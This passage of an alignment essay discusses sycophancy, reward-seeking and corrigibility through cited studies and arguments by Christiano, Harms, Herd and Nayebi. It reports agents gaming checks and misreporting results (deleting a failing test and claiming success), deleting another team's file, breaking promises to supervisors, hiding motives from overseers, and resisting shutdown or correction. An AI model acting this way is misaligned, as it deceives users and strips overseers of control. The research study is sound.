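Cotra compares AI developers to a child who has inherited a huge company and has to hire someone to run it. Some candidates want the company to do well. Others, the sycophants, want the child to believe it is doing well, and a third group, the schemers, want the company for themselves. Hubinger used the comparison to introduce the schemers. The sycophants are the easiest to mistake for deferential helpers, because they pay close attention to the child.

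Knowing more about a person can make a model more sycophantic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) tested models with two weeks of real interactions from 38 users. Models tended to agree with users more when given this context, and most of all when given a memory profile, which is a stored summary of the user. With a profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro's excessive agreement rose by 45 per cent. Models echoed a user's views more often only when they could infer those views from the context.

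A deferential helper also needs to know what Ruth thinks, and a sycophant can use the same knowledge to work out what she would like to hear. But some of the extra agreement did not depend on knowing the user. Llama 4 Scout became 15 per cent more agreeable when given synthetic context that came from no user.

### Beliefs about the grader

When an AI's grader rewards what its user wants, the AI's behaviour doesn't show which of them it is serving. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two possibilities by changing what models believed. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewards finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership insists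 on honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

Each copy then got a programming task that it could complete only with a forbidden tool, and it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, with no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. If it had been following the leadership, the two figures would have been reversed. For an earlier version the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so further training had made the model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader.

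The same trend appeared with trivial preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 programming tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and an invented European law. Their choices between users, leadership and the law changed much less.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models, one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. The method identified the right target in most tests, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests. The experiment is also limited as evidence about the released o3, because OpenAI gives its models safety training before release. But it does show that training on rewards alone can move a model towards the nearby pointer.

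These results also weaken Hubinger's reason for thinking that an AI wouldn't care about reward. He was right that transistors are awkward to point to, but a model that has read about machine learning has the concept of a grader, and a reference to "what the grader wants" may be as short as one to "what the user wants".

Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into the models because models often treat a preference stated in the prompt as a test. When one model saw such a conflict, it reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. A model that defers to people for this reason would pass any test of deference it expected somebody to grade.

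### How often agents cheat

Ordinary work gives agents many chances to satisfy a check without doing what the user wanted. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents take them. Its score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

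OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 per cent, according to Faisal. Google's newer models cheated less often, in 18.6 per cent of runs for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon.

The worst model cheats nearly 80 times as often as the best, and the length of a pointer can't explain a spread this wide. All these models learned from much the same human writing, so they should be about equally able to refer to "what the user wants" and "what passes the check." The most likely explanation is that developers differ in what they reward and how carefully they look for cheating, though Gray Swan's comparison doesn't isolate this because the models also differ in size and ability. If this explanation is right, training on rewards doesn't inevitably produce a pointer to "what passes the check."

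Misunderstanding the user doesn't explain the spread either. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning, models cheated in 33.0 per cent of runs, for instance by searching the internet for published solutions. The strictest instructions listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They reduced the rate to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more often than before. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about a prohibited action and then carrying it out.

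In real use, the only check on an agent's work is often a user reading its summary. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent. One agent had to convert a set of tests, couldn't convert one and deleted it. Its reasoning mentioned the deletion, but it told the user that the tests had been converted and added a green tick.

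A low rate of cheating is encouraging, but it has two possible explanations. Apollo Research asks on its *Scheming research* page whether models are becoming aligned or just getting better at doing what they believe their grader rewards. An agent that wanted only to pass would stop cheating once it expected someone to check, so its cheating rate would fall just as it would if the agent had become honest.

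One way to tell whether an AI cares about what people value or about signs of their approval is to change what seems acceptable and see whether its behaviour changes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments of this kind, with about 20,000 agents running on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 per cent of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem with no record of anyone's work, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record.

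These agents could still have done the work honestly, so many of them can't have cared much about doing the task properly. But they were not necessarily all pursuing acceptance, because most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected", which a model that cared only about passing should have avoided. Some of them may just have been imitating their teammates.

Chen and colleagues reduced deception and flattery with their training methods. They contrast these measurable faults with problems such as eliciting latent knowledge, where nobody has an objective score to train on. The vault's owner can penalise a reporter for every wrong answer she catches, but after this training the reporter may be wrong only about thefts she can't detect.

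### Whether a benefactor would go wrong in the same way

A benefactor that learned its standard from graders could make the same substitution. If developers reward an AI for promoting flourishing, it might come to care about whatever graders take for flourishing instead of flourishing itself. The calculation for 10,000 verdicts applies unchanged, because graders who can't tell whether a patient is happy will sometimes reward the appearance of happiness.

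In the closest experiment to training a benefactor, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some in areas outside their training, and kept the improvement when people tried to make them misbehave. They would probably have done worse if training had taught them only what to do in particular situations. But a general concern with what graders consider beneficial would also carry over to new areas, so the benchmarks can't show whether the models learned that concern or a benefactor's concern for people.

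An AI that defers to people may be somewhat more likely than a benefactor to end up caring about approval instead of what people value, because the person it serves is often also its judge. Ruth rates the assistant that is supposed to give her what she wants, and it is easy to confuse what she wants with what earns a high rating. Some parts of a benefactor's standard don't depend on anybody's opinion. A hospital can check whether C is alive in a year, and praise from C in the meantime won't change that. It is much harder to check whether his agreement to an operation reflected his own values or an hour of skilful pressure, because the signed form looks the same in both cases.

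Facts of this kind also have substitutes. If a hospital rewarded an AI for its patients' survival, the AI might recommend turning away the sickest ones. A benefactor that cared about pleasure could learn to aim at smiles or questionnaire answers. Developers would have to find these faults one at a time, as the duckling's trainer did.

As with an arbitrary translation, an AI that narrowly misses the intended values can still be a benefactor, for example by caring only about long life, but one that learned to care about Ruth's praise would not be deferential. Benefactor care may therefore be more likely to arise, partly because more mistakes still produce it, although people might not fare well under many of them. An AI that cared only about its grader's verdict would have neither kind of care, since it would amputate C's foot or leave it alone depending on which it expected the grader to prefer.

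## Intent alignment and corrigibility as simpler targets

Developers who doubt that they can give an AI either kind of care might choose a more modest target, such as an AI that does what one particular person wants, or at least lets that person correct it. Several researchers consider this easier than aiming at human values, but for different reasons: it might take less information to describe, a near miss might be easier to fix, or developers might be more likely to choose it because it suits them and their customers. The reply about pointers depends on description length, so evidence that a target is correctable or popular doesn't support it.

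### Trying to do what someone wants

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano called an AI aligned with its operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He called this property intent alignment on the podcast AXRP (2021). H is the AI's principal, the person or group whose instructions and corrections it should follow.

The definition concerns an AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. Suppose an assistant buys apples for H because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano would still call the assistant aligned, because its goal is to do what H wants and it is only mistaken about what that is. If it learned more about H, it would buy oranges without any change in its goal. Intent alignment is therefore a short pointer of the kind the reply requires.

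But Christiano called his definition extremely imprecise. He thought "what H wants" was even more problematic than "trying", and he counted clarifying that phrase as part of the alignment problem. If H is Ruth, the phrase can still be read in all the ways it could before. One critic asked how to distinguish an AI that is wrong about what its user wants from one that is pursuing something unrelated. An AI that inferred people's values using false assumptions about their mistakes could get those values completely wrong while trying to serve them.

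Intent alignment is also narrower than deferential care. An employer may want her parents to be well looked after without wanting her accountant to do it. An intent-aligned accountant would just do the accounts, while one who cared about everything she valued might also visit her parents, at least if he thought she wouldn't mind.

### A basin of attraction

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept and assist correction, modification and shutdown by its principal. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano used the word more broadly, to include keeping people informed, helping them clarify their preferences and leaving them in control of their resources. He claimed that corrigibility has a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that an AI that starts out roughly corrigible will tend to become more so.

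Christiano argues that an AI can have a slightly wrong idea of what its overseer wants and still know that the overseer would like the error fixed, so it will help to fix it. If it designs a successor, it will try to make the successor share the overseer's preferences instead of its own distorted version of them. An AI that has its own long-term values, and accepts correction only because this serves them, has no such reason to help fix errors in those values. Even a small difference between its values and the overseer's could make the two adversaries. Christiano compared this to walking along a balance beam, where any slip is a fall, and corrigibility to walking along the bottom of a ravine.

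None of this requires corrigibility to have a short description. Christiano didn't expect anyone to specify it in a way that was both simple and useful in an algorithm, and he gave roughly even odds that there is a clean concept people could articulate in advance. But he thought corrigible behaviour is easy to learn. An AI doesn't need a detailed model of people to predict that they want it to turn off when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them.

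The AI does have to start inside the basin. An AI that cared only about approval could also predict that its overseer would want to change its motives, and might therefore hide them.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms (2024), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *0. CAST* that corrigibility is simpler than human values, and he has called it "vastly simpler." He proposed that developers who insist on building very powerful AI should make corrigibility its only ultimate goal. He describes a corrigible agent as one that thinks of itself as a flawed tool and tries to give its principal the power to fix its flaws. In his view, obedience, honesty, caution and willingness to be shut down all follow from this single idea.

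A single idea would save a lot of description. Harms lists more than 30 properties people would want in such an agent, including not working too fast for anyone to follow. Naming 30 properties at 50 bits per reference would take 1,500 bits, not counting any rule for settling conflicts between them. He compares the list to a shipbuilder's list of parts. A builder who works only from the parts list will probably launch a ship that capsizes, while one who understands seaworthiness can work out what is missing.

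Harms was comparing corrigibility with a goal that is directly about doing good, which is closer to a benefactor's full theory than to a pointer. He considered the pointer, "want the same things as the principal", separately. He thought it was pretty simple, and it was the goal he would try to train if he were aiming at alignment directly. He objected that it postpones identifying what the principal wants until the AI is in use, when that can still go wrong. This objection is a reason to expect errors, but it doesn't make the pointer longer to describe. Corrigibility would take about 200 bits by the same rough count that gave 200 for a careful version of deference, with one reference each for the principal, the AI itself, correction, and whatever rules out manipulation.

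The count assumes that the AI already has these concepts. Harms thinks corrigibility is simpler than goodness even in terms of human concepts, since people have been trying to work out what is good for a very long time and haven't finished. But he finds one counterargument compelling, which is that a model trained on human writing might more easily imitate a truly good person than a corrigible one, because hardly anybody is truly corrigible.

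Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, give some evidence for this. They warn that the word "corrigibility" has unhelpful associations for language models, such as ethical reasoning and balancing the interests of different groups. So they use the word "anapartistic" instead and explain it with short stories, each labelled true or false. In one, the principal tells the agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent gives the unexpired tins to a food bank. This story is labelled false because the agent is pursuing something other than its principal's control.

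If a model needs pages of such stories to identify the concept, the pointer takes thousands of bits, not 50. A model might still have the concept under another name. The closest human example Harms gives is a very good personal assistant, and training data includes plenty of text about those. Potham and Harms propose training models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters to be purely corrigible, but they report no results.

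Jeremy Gillen, a former research fellow at the same institute, debated Harms in November 2025 on a show hosted by Liron Shapira. Gillen had more trouble than Harms seeing a simple core in corrigibility, but he didn't think it was more complex than human values, and said he had no good way to judge. Harms suggested asking many people what a perfectly corrigible agent would do in various situations. If their answers agreed, that would be strong evidence for a single natural concept.

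### Five values in an off-switch game

One formal argument for aiming at a small set of values comes from Nayebi. His *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026) cites his related work, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), as showing that alignment becomes inherently inefficient when the number of objectives grows too large. This holds even if the agents are rational, have unlimited computing power, and need only reach approximate alignment with high probability.

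He then offers a small set that is enough for corrigibility in a simple game. An assistant can act at once and disable its off switch, wait for a human's approval, or shut itself down. If it waits, the human either lets it act or turns it off. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five scores:

- deference, which is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting at once or shutting itself down
- keeping the off switch working
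- truthfulness, which is +1 if everything it tells the human is true and −1 otherwise
- caution, which falls if its action changes what is possible afterwards
- success at its task, which lies between −B and B

The weights have to decrease by large enough steps. With B = 1, for example, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 can work. An assistant that acts without waiting loses 14 points for deference and can gain at most 8 for truthfulness, 3 for caution and 2 for its task, a total of 13, so it always waits. Nayebi proved that under such weights every optimal assistant waits, tells the truth and keeps the switch working. He extended the guarantee to longer games and to agents that create other agents, with a limit on the probability of failure when the assistant has learned the scores imperfectly.

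The theorem concerns the difficulty of aligning an AI with many objectives. It doesn't compare the lengths of two goals. An AI that pointed to "what people want" might have only one objective, but it would still have to find out what they wanted, so some of the difficulty might reappear later, as Harms said of the same pointer. The theorem therefore counts most clearly against a benefactor that has to learn a long list of goods one by one.

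The rules of the game also remove much of the difficulty of corrigibility, because they already specify the off switch, the human and the act of waiting, which a real AI would have to recognise for itself. Nayebi's definition of truthfulness shows how much such specifications matter, because an assistant that says only true things can still choose which ones to say.

### What counts as manipulation

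Harms calls manipulation the hard part of corrigibility. An AI that accepts every correction still isn't under anyone's control if it can decide which corrections people want to make.

Suppose an AI had advised C about his foot. It could truthfully have stressed either the danger of refusing the amputation, or the danger of the operation and the chance that a milder treatment would work. If the AI could predict how C would respond to each framing, it would be choosing his answer when it chose its words. Silence would affect him too, and a rule against influencing him at all would prevent the AI from giving advice.

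The AI therefore needs a way to tell advice from manipulation. It could check whether its words bring C closer to what he really values, but that would require the account of his values that corrigibility was supposed to make unnecessary. Christiano's approach was to have the AI predict whether the person would object. Yudkowsky had suggested that only a human would find this prediction easy, but Christiano thought that judging whether a described plan misleads somebody is objectively easier than devising the plan.

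He is probably right about lies and concealment. The harder cases are those in which the AI also influences what people object to. C might be content with how an AI persuaded him because the AI had also persuaded him that its methods were acceptable. To rule this out, the AI would have to ask what C would have said without its influence, or with a fuller understanding of that influence. It would then have to choose between versions of C, as a deferential helper does. One commenter on Christiano's definition worried that an AI might sincerely offer arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Neither the AI nor the people it persuaded would then know that anyone was being misled.

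### A formula that rewards ruin

Harms tried to define corrigibility without assuming that the AI knows what its principal values. His formula measures how much power the AI leaves the principal, using values drawn at random from a fixed range of possible ones. In a simplified version, v and v′ are two independent draws, and f(v′, v) is the outcome the AI brings about when the principal's real values are v′ but their choices express v:

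power = average of [ v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′)) ]

The first term is how well v does when the principal's choices express v, and the second is how well v does when they express something else. Harms expected an AI that maximised the difference to follow whatever its principal's choices expressed, even if it knew everything about them.

In 2025 he realised that another policy scores higher. Under that policy, the AI checks whether the principal's choices match their real values. If they don't match, it follows the choices. If they do match, it makes the world as terrible as it can by as many standards as possible.

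For example, suppose there are ten equally likely sets of values, each with a different best outcome. Under each set, its best outcome is worth 1, the other nine are worth 0, and a ruined world is worth −1.

| The AI's policy | First term | Second term | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always do what the choices express | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Ruin the world if choices match real values | 0.8 | −1 | 1.8 |

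In the first term, the two random draws match only one time in ten, so a policy of ruining the world whenever they match rarely does harm. In the second term they always match, so the world is always ruined, and subtracting that terrible result raises the score. But real people's choices usually express their values, so in actual use the AI would nearly always find a match and ruin the world.

Dropping the second term would make obedience the better policy in this example, by 1 to 0.8. Harms considered that fix but saw a new problem. When the principal's words were ambiguous, the AI would tend to do what most possible values would favour, which might include gathering power for itself until the principal clarified them. He abandoned the formula and kept it only as a cautionary tale. None of the researchers who had read his work seemed to have noticed the flaw.

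Corrigibility may be simple despite this failure, because a simple idea can be hard to put into mathematics. But Harms still has no exact definition whose length could be measured. Like the minus signs in Armstrong and Mindermann's account of Ruth, the failure also shows that a formula's brevity matters little if the formula is slightly wrong.

### Whether a near miss is recoverable

In Shapira's debate, Harms distinguished ease of correction from simplicity more sharply than he had before. He said wanting as much diamond as possible is a simpler goal than corrigibility, but corrigibility might be easier to achieve. An AI that ended up with a goal slightly different from maximizing diamond would defend that goal against correction. A nearly corrigible AI might notice a way somebody could make it misbehave, tell its developers, and let them change it.

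Gillen agreed that this would be valuable. He preferred corrigibility to human values as a target because it leaves more room for error, whereas an AI that acts on its own understanding of human values has to be right the first time. But he doubted that developers could reach corrigibility by finding flaws and patching them.

Harms, who came to share much of this doubt, explained it using the example of an engine that makes a grinding noise. A mechanic can adjust the engine until the noise stops, but has to drive the car to find out whether the problem is gone. Developers can't safely run the equivalent test on an AI powerful enough to take over. Without a good theory of how its mind works, they may keep training it until they can no longer see the flaw and conclude that they have fixed it. Kutasov and colleagues' training on near-copies of the blackmail tests was a mild case of this.

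Harms also withdrew part of his picture of the basin. He had imagined an almost corrigible AI as a ball near the bottom of a valley, needing only a small push. But two AIs can behave almost identically yet have very different minds. If a certain kind of network could come close to corrigibility but never reach it, developers would have to build a different kind of AI to get there, which could put them back outside the basin.

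Yudkowsky objected earlier that corrigibility goes against the tendencies of any mind that is good at achieving goals, because almost every goal is easier to achieve if the mind stays switched on and nobody changes the goal. He compared training an AI to be corrigible with training a system on a lot of ordinary arithmetic and then teaching it that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might give that answer in training and then go back to ordinary addition on new problems.

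Christiano answered that overseers have preferences about whether their AI protects its own goals, and that an AI which acts on their preferences will take these into account too. Harms considers Yudkowsky's argument perhaps the best one against his own proposal. In 2024, he knew of no published experiment that demonstrated the effect, and he couldn't say whether it would be stronger than the tendency of a nearly corrigible AI to help with its own correction.

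Yudkowsky's objection is compatible with corrigibility having a short description. According to Arbital's discussion of the problem, corrigibility may have a compact core that would be the same if aliens were building the AI. Harms thinks corrigibility may well be a natural concept, meaning one that many kinds of mind would discover, without being a property that learning tends to produce. If he is right, an AI could easily understand corrigibility and still be unlikely to become corrigible.

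### Following instructions

Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, argued in 2024 for building an AI that wants to follow its principal's instructions as the principal meant them. Developers were already close to using this target. Herd compares such an AI to a good employee. She may be certain that her boss needs a holiday, but she doesn't cancel a month of his meetings without asking, and she repeats back what she thinks he wants before starting a big task. Nobody has to settle what is good for people before building this AI, because the principal can keep deciding that while using it.

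Herd expected developers to choose this target because it keeps them in control and suits the products they sell. A commenter added that few customers would pay for a version of GPT-4 that did whatever was best for humanity.

A year later, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd (2025) wrote that he had become more confident that developers would choose instruction-following but less confident that it would be easy. These changes are compatible, since developers might choose a target for its convenience even if it turned out to be complicated.

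The first problem Herd discusses makes the target longer. An AI trained to carry out its latest instruction has a reason to resist a new one that would keep it from finishing, such as an order to stop fetching coffee. Developers could have it care most about following the next instruction, but then it would have a reason to avoid being shut down, since an AI that is off can't follow instructions. Herd proposes ranking the AI's goals, with shutting down on request first, staying open to new instructions second, and the current task third. He calls this a clumsy hack, though he notes that current models handle ranked goals fairly well. The goal is then more than "do what the principal says", but it is still only a few hundred bits long if each rank takes another reference or two.

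An AI also has to recognise its principal, resist impostors, and know what to do if the principal dies or if several principals disagree. Users regularly get language models to break their rules with clever prompts, and more training in obedience could make models obey the wrong people more readily. Even a perfectly obedient AI would be only as safe as its instructions. Herd worries that many people might end up controlling AIs that can improve themselves and invent weapons, and that whoever attacks first would have an advantage.

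Developers also don't train for obedience alone. Herd says models are trained to predict text, follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems. He expects a system that can remember its own conclusions to reinterpret this mix of goals over time, with results that are hard to predict. Harms opposes mixing goals because he thinks an AI with a second ultimate goal may resist correction to protect it. By his standard, GPT-5 isn't properly corrigible, since it will refuse a harmless request such as one for Beatles lyrics.

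One reader told Herd that the refusals can't stay simple. As AIs become more capable, there will be more ways for a request to hurt someone other than the user, and no list of forbidden actions will cover them all. The AI will have to weigh the consequences for other people, which requires understanding what they value. If the reader is right, an instruction-following product that is safe to sell will need some of the description of human values that instruction-following was supposed to avoid.

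### From a principal to people in general

These targets differ from deferential care even when they work. Suppose Alice often eats ice cream to cheer herself up. One day she is sad and sends her AI to buy groceries, without mentioning ice cream. A sale leaves the AI with money to spare, and it believes Alice would want ice cream if she were there. Harms used this case in a discussion of his proposal, and he and a commenter agreed that an AI aligned with Alice's values would buy the ice cream, while a corrigible one would not, because she hadn't asked for it.

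The difference is larger for everyone except the principal. Potham and Harms count it as a failure that the agent gave the tins to a food bank, even though it was helping hungry strangers. Harms accepts that if a principal ordered a biological weapon, a purely corrigible AI would ask repeatedly whether the principal understood the consequences, and would then build it. Nayebi proved that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent in his game, so a perfectly correctable AI can do harm and one that resists correction can do good. His design guarantees that the human is no worse off on average only if the human always turns the assistant off when its action looks worse than shutdown, and shutting down isn't harmful to begin with.

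Caring about people may take only slightly more information to specify than serving a principal, even though the two goals can lead to completely different treatment of a stranger. Replacing "this company" with "everyone" adds no bits, but the AI would then also need a rule for settling conflicts, which might take another 50.

In a 2025 essay on how human-like safe motivations need to be, Carlsmith argued that an AI with alien motivations can still be safe, as long as it follows instructions safely in the situations that matter. If so, developers may not need an AI that cares about anybody. But Christiano and Soares were arguing about an AI that had already taken power, which means its developers had failed to make it follow instructions. What such an AI would still care about depends on what training produces when it misses its target.

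Corrigibility is a reason not to expect simple dispositions to arise unless someone aims for them. Harms thinks it has a very simple core, but also says that it is rare in animals and that humans are almost never truly corrigible. Natural selection would not have favoured creatures that let others rewrite their goals, however simple that disposition is to describe. Kindness is far more common in people, and in the writing that language models learn from, whether or not it takes more bits to describe.
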